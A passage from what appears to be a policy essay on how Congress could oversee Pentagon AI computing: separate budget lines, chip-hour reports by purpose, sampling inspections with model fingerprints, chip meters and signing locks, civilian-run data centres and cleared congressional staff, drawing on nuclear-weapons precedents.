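A separate budget line would show Congress how much the Pentagon spends on AI chips, rented processing, and the power and staff to run them. It would also stop commands from quietly moving money into compute, because officials generally need the agreement of congressional committees to move large sums between lines. Lackey's proposed line for AI software would leave out hardware, and the Senate committee's proposed line for a robotics command would cover only that command.

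This would reduce flexibility, because a headquarters that needed more computing power in the middle of a war might wait weeks for permission. Congress could avoid this at first by asking only for a yearly table that adds up spending from all the existing accounts, much as the Pentagon already does for its cyber forces. That would show members the total while leaving commanders free to move the money.

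A budget line would miss compute that suppliers include in the price of something else. If a company sells finished intelligence reports to the Pentagon at $500 each, the budget would show no spending on compute, however many chips the company uses. Congress could require large suppliers to state how many chip-hours they used for the work on each invoice. Suppliers would resist because competitors could work out their costs from the figures, so the figures would have to stay confidential.

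### Putting a price on compute received as rent

If a developer provides compute instead of paying rent, that compute needs a price before it can appear in any budget table. To check that the developer isn't overcharging, an independent appraiser could compare its price with what the government pays for similar processing under its cloud contracts. The appraisal would cost little compared with a lease worth $250 million over 25 years.

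Few sellers offer anything comparable to a secure site on an Army base, so any appraisal would be open to dispute. A chip-hour is also a poor unit for a long contract. If the developer kept its original chips while newer ones became three times as fast, the Army would get the promised hours but only a third of the processing that new chips could provide in that time. The contract should therefore promise an amount of processing or require the developer to replace its chips on a schedule.

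Congress could go further than Garamendi's amendment and subtract the appraised value from the Army's computing budget. The Army would then gain no extra compute without a vote, but it would have less reason to bargain for a good rent.

### Reports of chip-hours by purpose

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours available each year. Its scheduling software normally records which account ran each job and for how long. If users also had to state each job's purpose, a yearly report could show how many chip-hours went to office work, training models, intelligence or targeting. The extra cost would be small, at least where the records already exist.

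Such a report should include small uses. The twelve chips that could process 10 million private messages a day would use about 105,000 chip-hours a year, or 0.12 per cent of the total. A report that listed only uses above 1 per cent would omit this work. Congress could instead require an entry for any job that selects targets or analyses data about the country's own citizens, however few hours it takes.

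The reports would depend on honest labels. An officer reading citizens' messages without permission would probably label it as something else. But he would have to lie in a written record, which would make him easier to punish if someone found out.

### Inspectors who can read the machines

Inspectors could check the labels if they had access to the logs and the models. They could use digital fingerprints, which are short numbers calculated from all of a model's parameters. Changing even one parameter almost always changes the fingerprint. If the system recorded the fingerprint of the model each job ran, an inspector could tell if a job labelled "logistics" had run the targeting model. The fingerprint would not show whether an officer had used a general-purpose model for a forbidden purpose, so the inspector would also need to read a sample of the requests.

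The rarer the abuse, the more chip-hours inspectors must check. An inspector would have to examine about 2,500 randomly chosen chip-hours from the 10,000-chip data centre to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one hour of the twelve-chip surveillance job. At half an hour each, that is about eight months' work for one person. If the same job were hidden among the 920,000 chips that the $46 billion request might buy, the sample would grow to about 230,000 chip-hours and occupy some 64 inspectors for a year. At $250,000 each, they would cost $16 million, or 0.03 per cent of the request. These figures assume that inspectors recognise the abuse when they examine it, which skilled officers would try to prevent.

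Whom the inspectors work for also matters. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025. The law lets a defence secretary stop some of that office's audits to protect operational plans or intelligence, though Congress must be notified. Inspectors from the GAO would be harder for the executive to dismiss. But they would need a clear legal right to enter classified systems, and the Pentagon would object that giving more people access increases the risk of spying.

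### Meters and locks on the chips

An administrator can alter an ordinary log, but a meter built into the chip could sign each record with a secret key so that an inspector could detect a change. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a version of this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on rules for training large models. In his scheme, chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, and the owner keeps a record of how it trained each declared model. Inspectors check the fingerprints from a sample of chips against those records, because a fingerprint that matches none of them suggests an undeclared model.

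Random sampling is better at detecting large training runs than small surveillance jobs. If a secret run used 5,000 of 100,000 chips, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 times in 100. If a surveillance job used only twelve chips, the same sample would include one of them less than once in 100 times.

Recent American bills on chip security have concerned exports. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require sellers to be able to verify the location of advanced chips sent abroad. A location check would not show what a chip in a Pentagon data centre was doing, but spending on such checks might cover some of the engineering that a meter needs. The full system would take years, because today's chips lack some of the necessary parts.

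The strongest objection is that an enemy could attack the meter. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building back doors and kill switches into chips would help hackers. A meter that can only record is less dangerous than one that can also shut the chip down, but a spy who read its records would learn a good deal about American operations.

Civilians could also add a lock like Kennedy's. A server would load a model only if a civilian office had digitally signed it, much as O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors propose that government chips block uncertified AI agents. The lock would keep out unapproved models but would not stop an officer from using an approved one for a forbidden purpose. The office would also need someone available at all hours to sign urgent repairs.

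### Civilians running the data centres

A civilian department already runs computers for secret military work. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, the NNSA's contractor operates El Capitan, a supercomputer with more than 40,000 accelerator chips, to simulate nuclear warheads. The Pentagon's proposed data centres could work the same way, with civilian engineers holding the administrator accounts and military users submitting jobs.

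Civilian operators would make it harder for officers to start a secret programme, because someone outside the armed forces would see every large job. They need not cost much more than military operators, since somebody has to run the machines anyway. But Site Baker shows how civilian control could come to exist in name only. If the civilian department employed a dozen managers and borrowed hundreds of technicians from the armed forces, the managers would have to rely on those technicians to tell them what the machines were doing.

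The armed forces could repeat their 1948 argument that divided control risks confusion. The argument is convincing for chips aboard a ship or near a battlefield, where a unit may lose contact with civilian operators, but it is weaker for a large training centre in Utah, because a five-week training run can usually be delayed an hour while an engineer checks an order.

Civilian operators would help Congress less. The energy and defence secretaries both serve the president, so moving the machines from one department to the other would not restrain a president who wanted to misuse them. Congress could at least require the operators to report to it directly.

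### Staff in Congress who can understand the reports

The 1946 act created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house and its own technical experts. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Pentagon. The committee also investigated on its own. In 1960 some of its members toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons aboard allied aircraft on alert. The Pentagon had not told the committee of the decision to put them there. The members' report recommended fitting the weapons with locks, more than a year before Kennedy ordered it.

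A similar staff for military AI would be cheap, since twelve specialists at $250,000 each would cost $3 million a year. Without them, Congress might receive excellent logs that nobody working for it could interpret. The specialists would be particularly useful for checking reports written with AI, because they could ask for the data behind a figure and recalculate it.

Congressional staff would depend on the executive branch for their security clearances, and a hostile administration could delay them. The staff might also become too sympathetic to the programmes they oversee. Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977, after critics complained that it promoted the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee. Regular staff turnover would help, though the committees would lose some expertise.

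### Would the controls slow operations and expose secrets?

The 1955 alert exposed delays that support the military's argument about speed. An officer with three minutes to judge a target can't spend two of them explaining his use of processing time. But a budget table, a rental price and a yearly report take no time during an operation, and a meter can record a job while it runs. Only civilian operation and the lock on models could make a commander wait.

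The nuclear precedent also included a procedure for emergencies. From 1956 senior commanders could declare a defence emergency, which automatically transferred the commission's weapons to the armed forces. In 1960 the government limited the power to order the transfer to the Joint Chiefs or higher authority. A compute rule could likewise let a senior commander load an unapproved model in an emergency, if the system recorded it and civilians were told within a day. Civilians could then question any headquarters that declared emergencies frequently.

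Secrecy is a harder problem, because chip-hour figures can reveal plans. An enemy who learned that the Navy had tripled its processing for submarine detection would have a valuable clue. Congress could receive such figures in a classified report a few months late, while the public saw only the total. The delay would protect most operations, but not programmes that run for years.

During the Cold War, officials found ways to let civilians approve secret numbers. When Eisenhower authorised the dispersal of nuclear weapons, he signed letters that left out the number of weapons. A separate paper, sent to his aide General Andrew Goodpaster, listed the numbers and showed which sentences they belonged in. The president knew what he was approving, and someone who stole only a letter would not have learned the size of the deployment.
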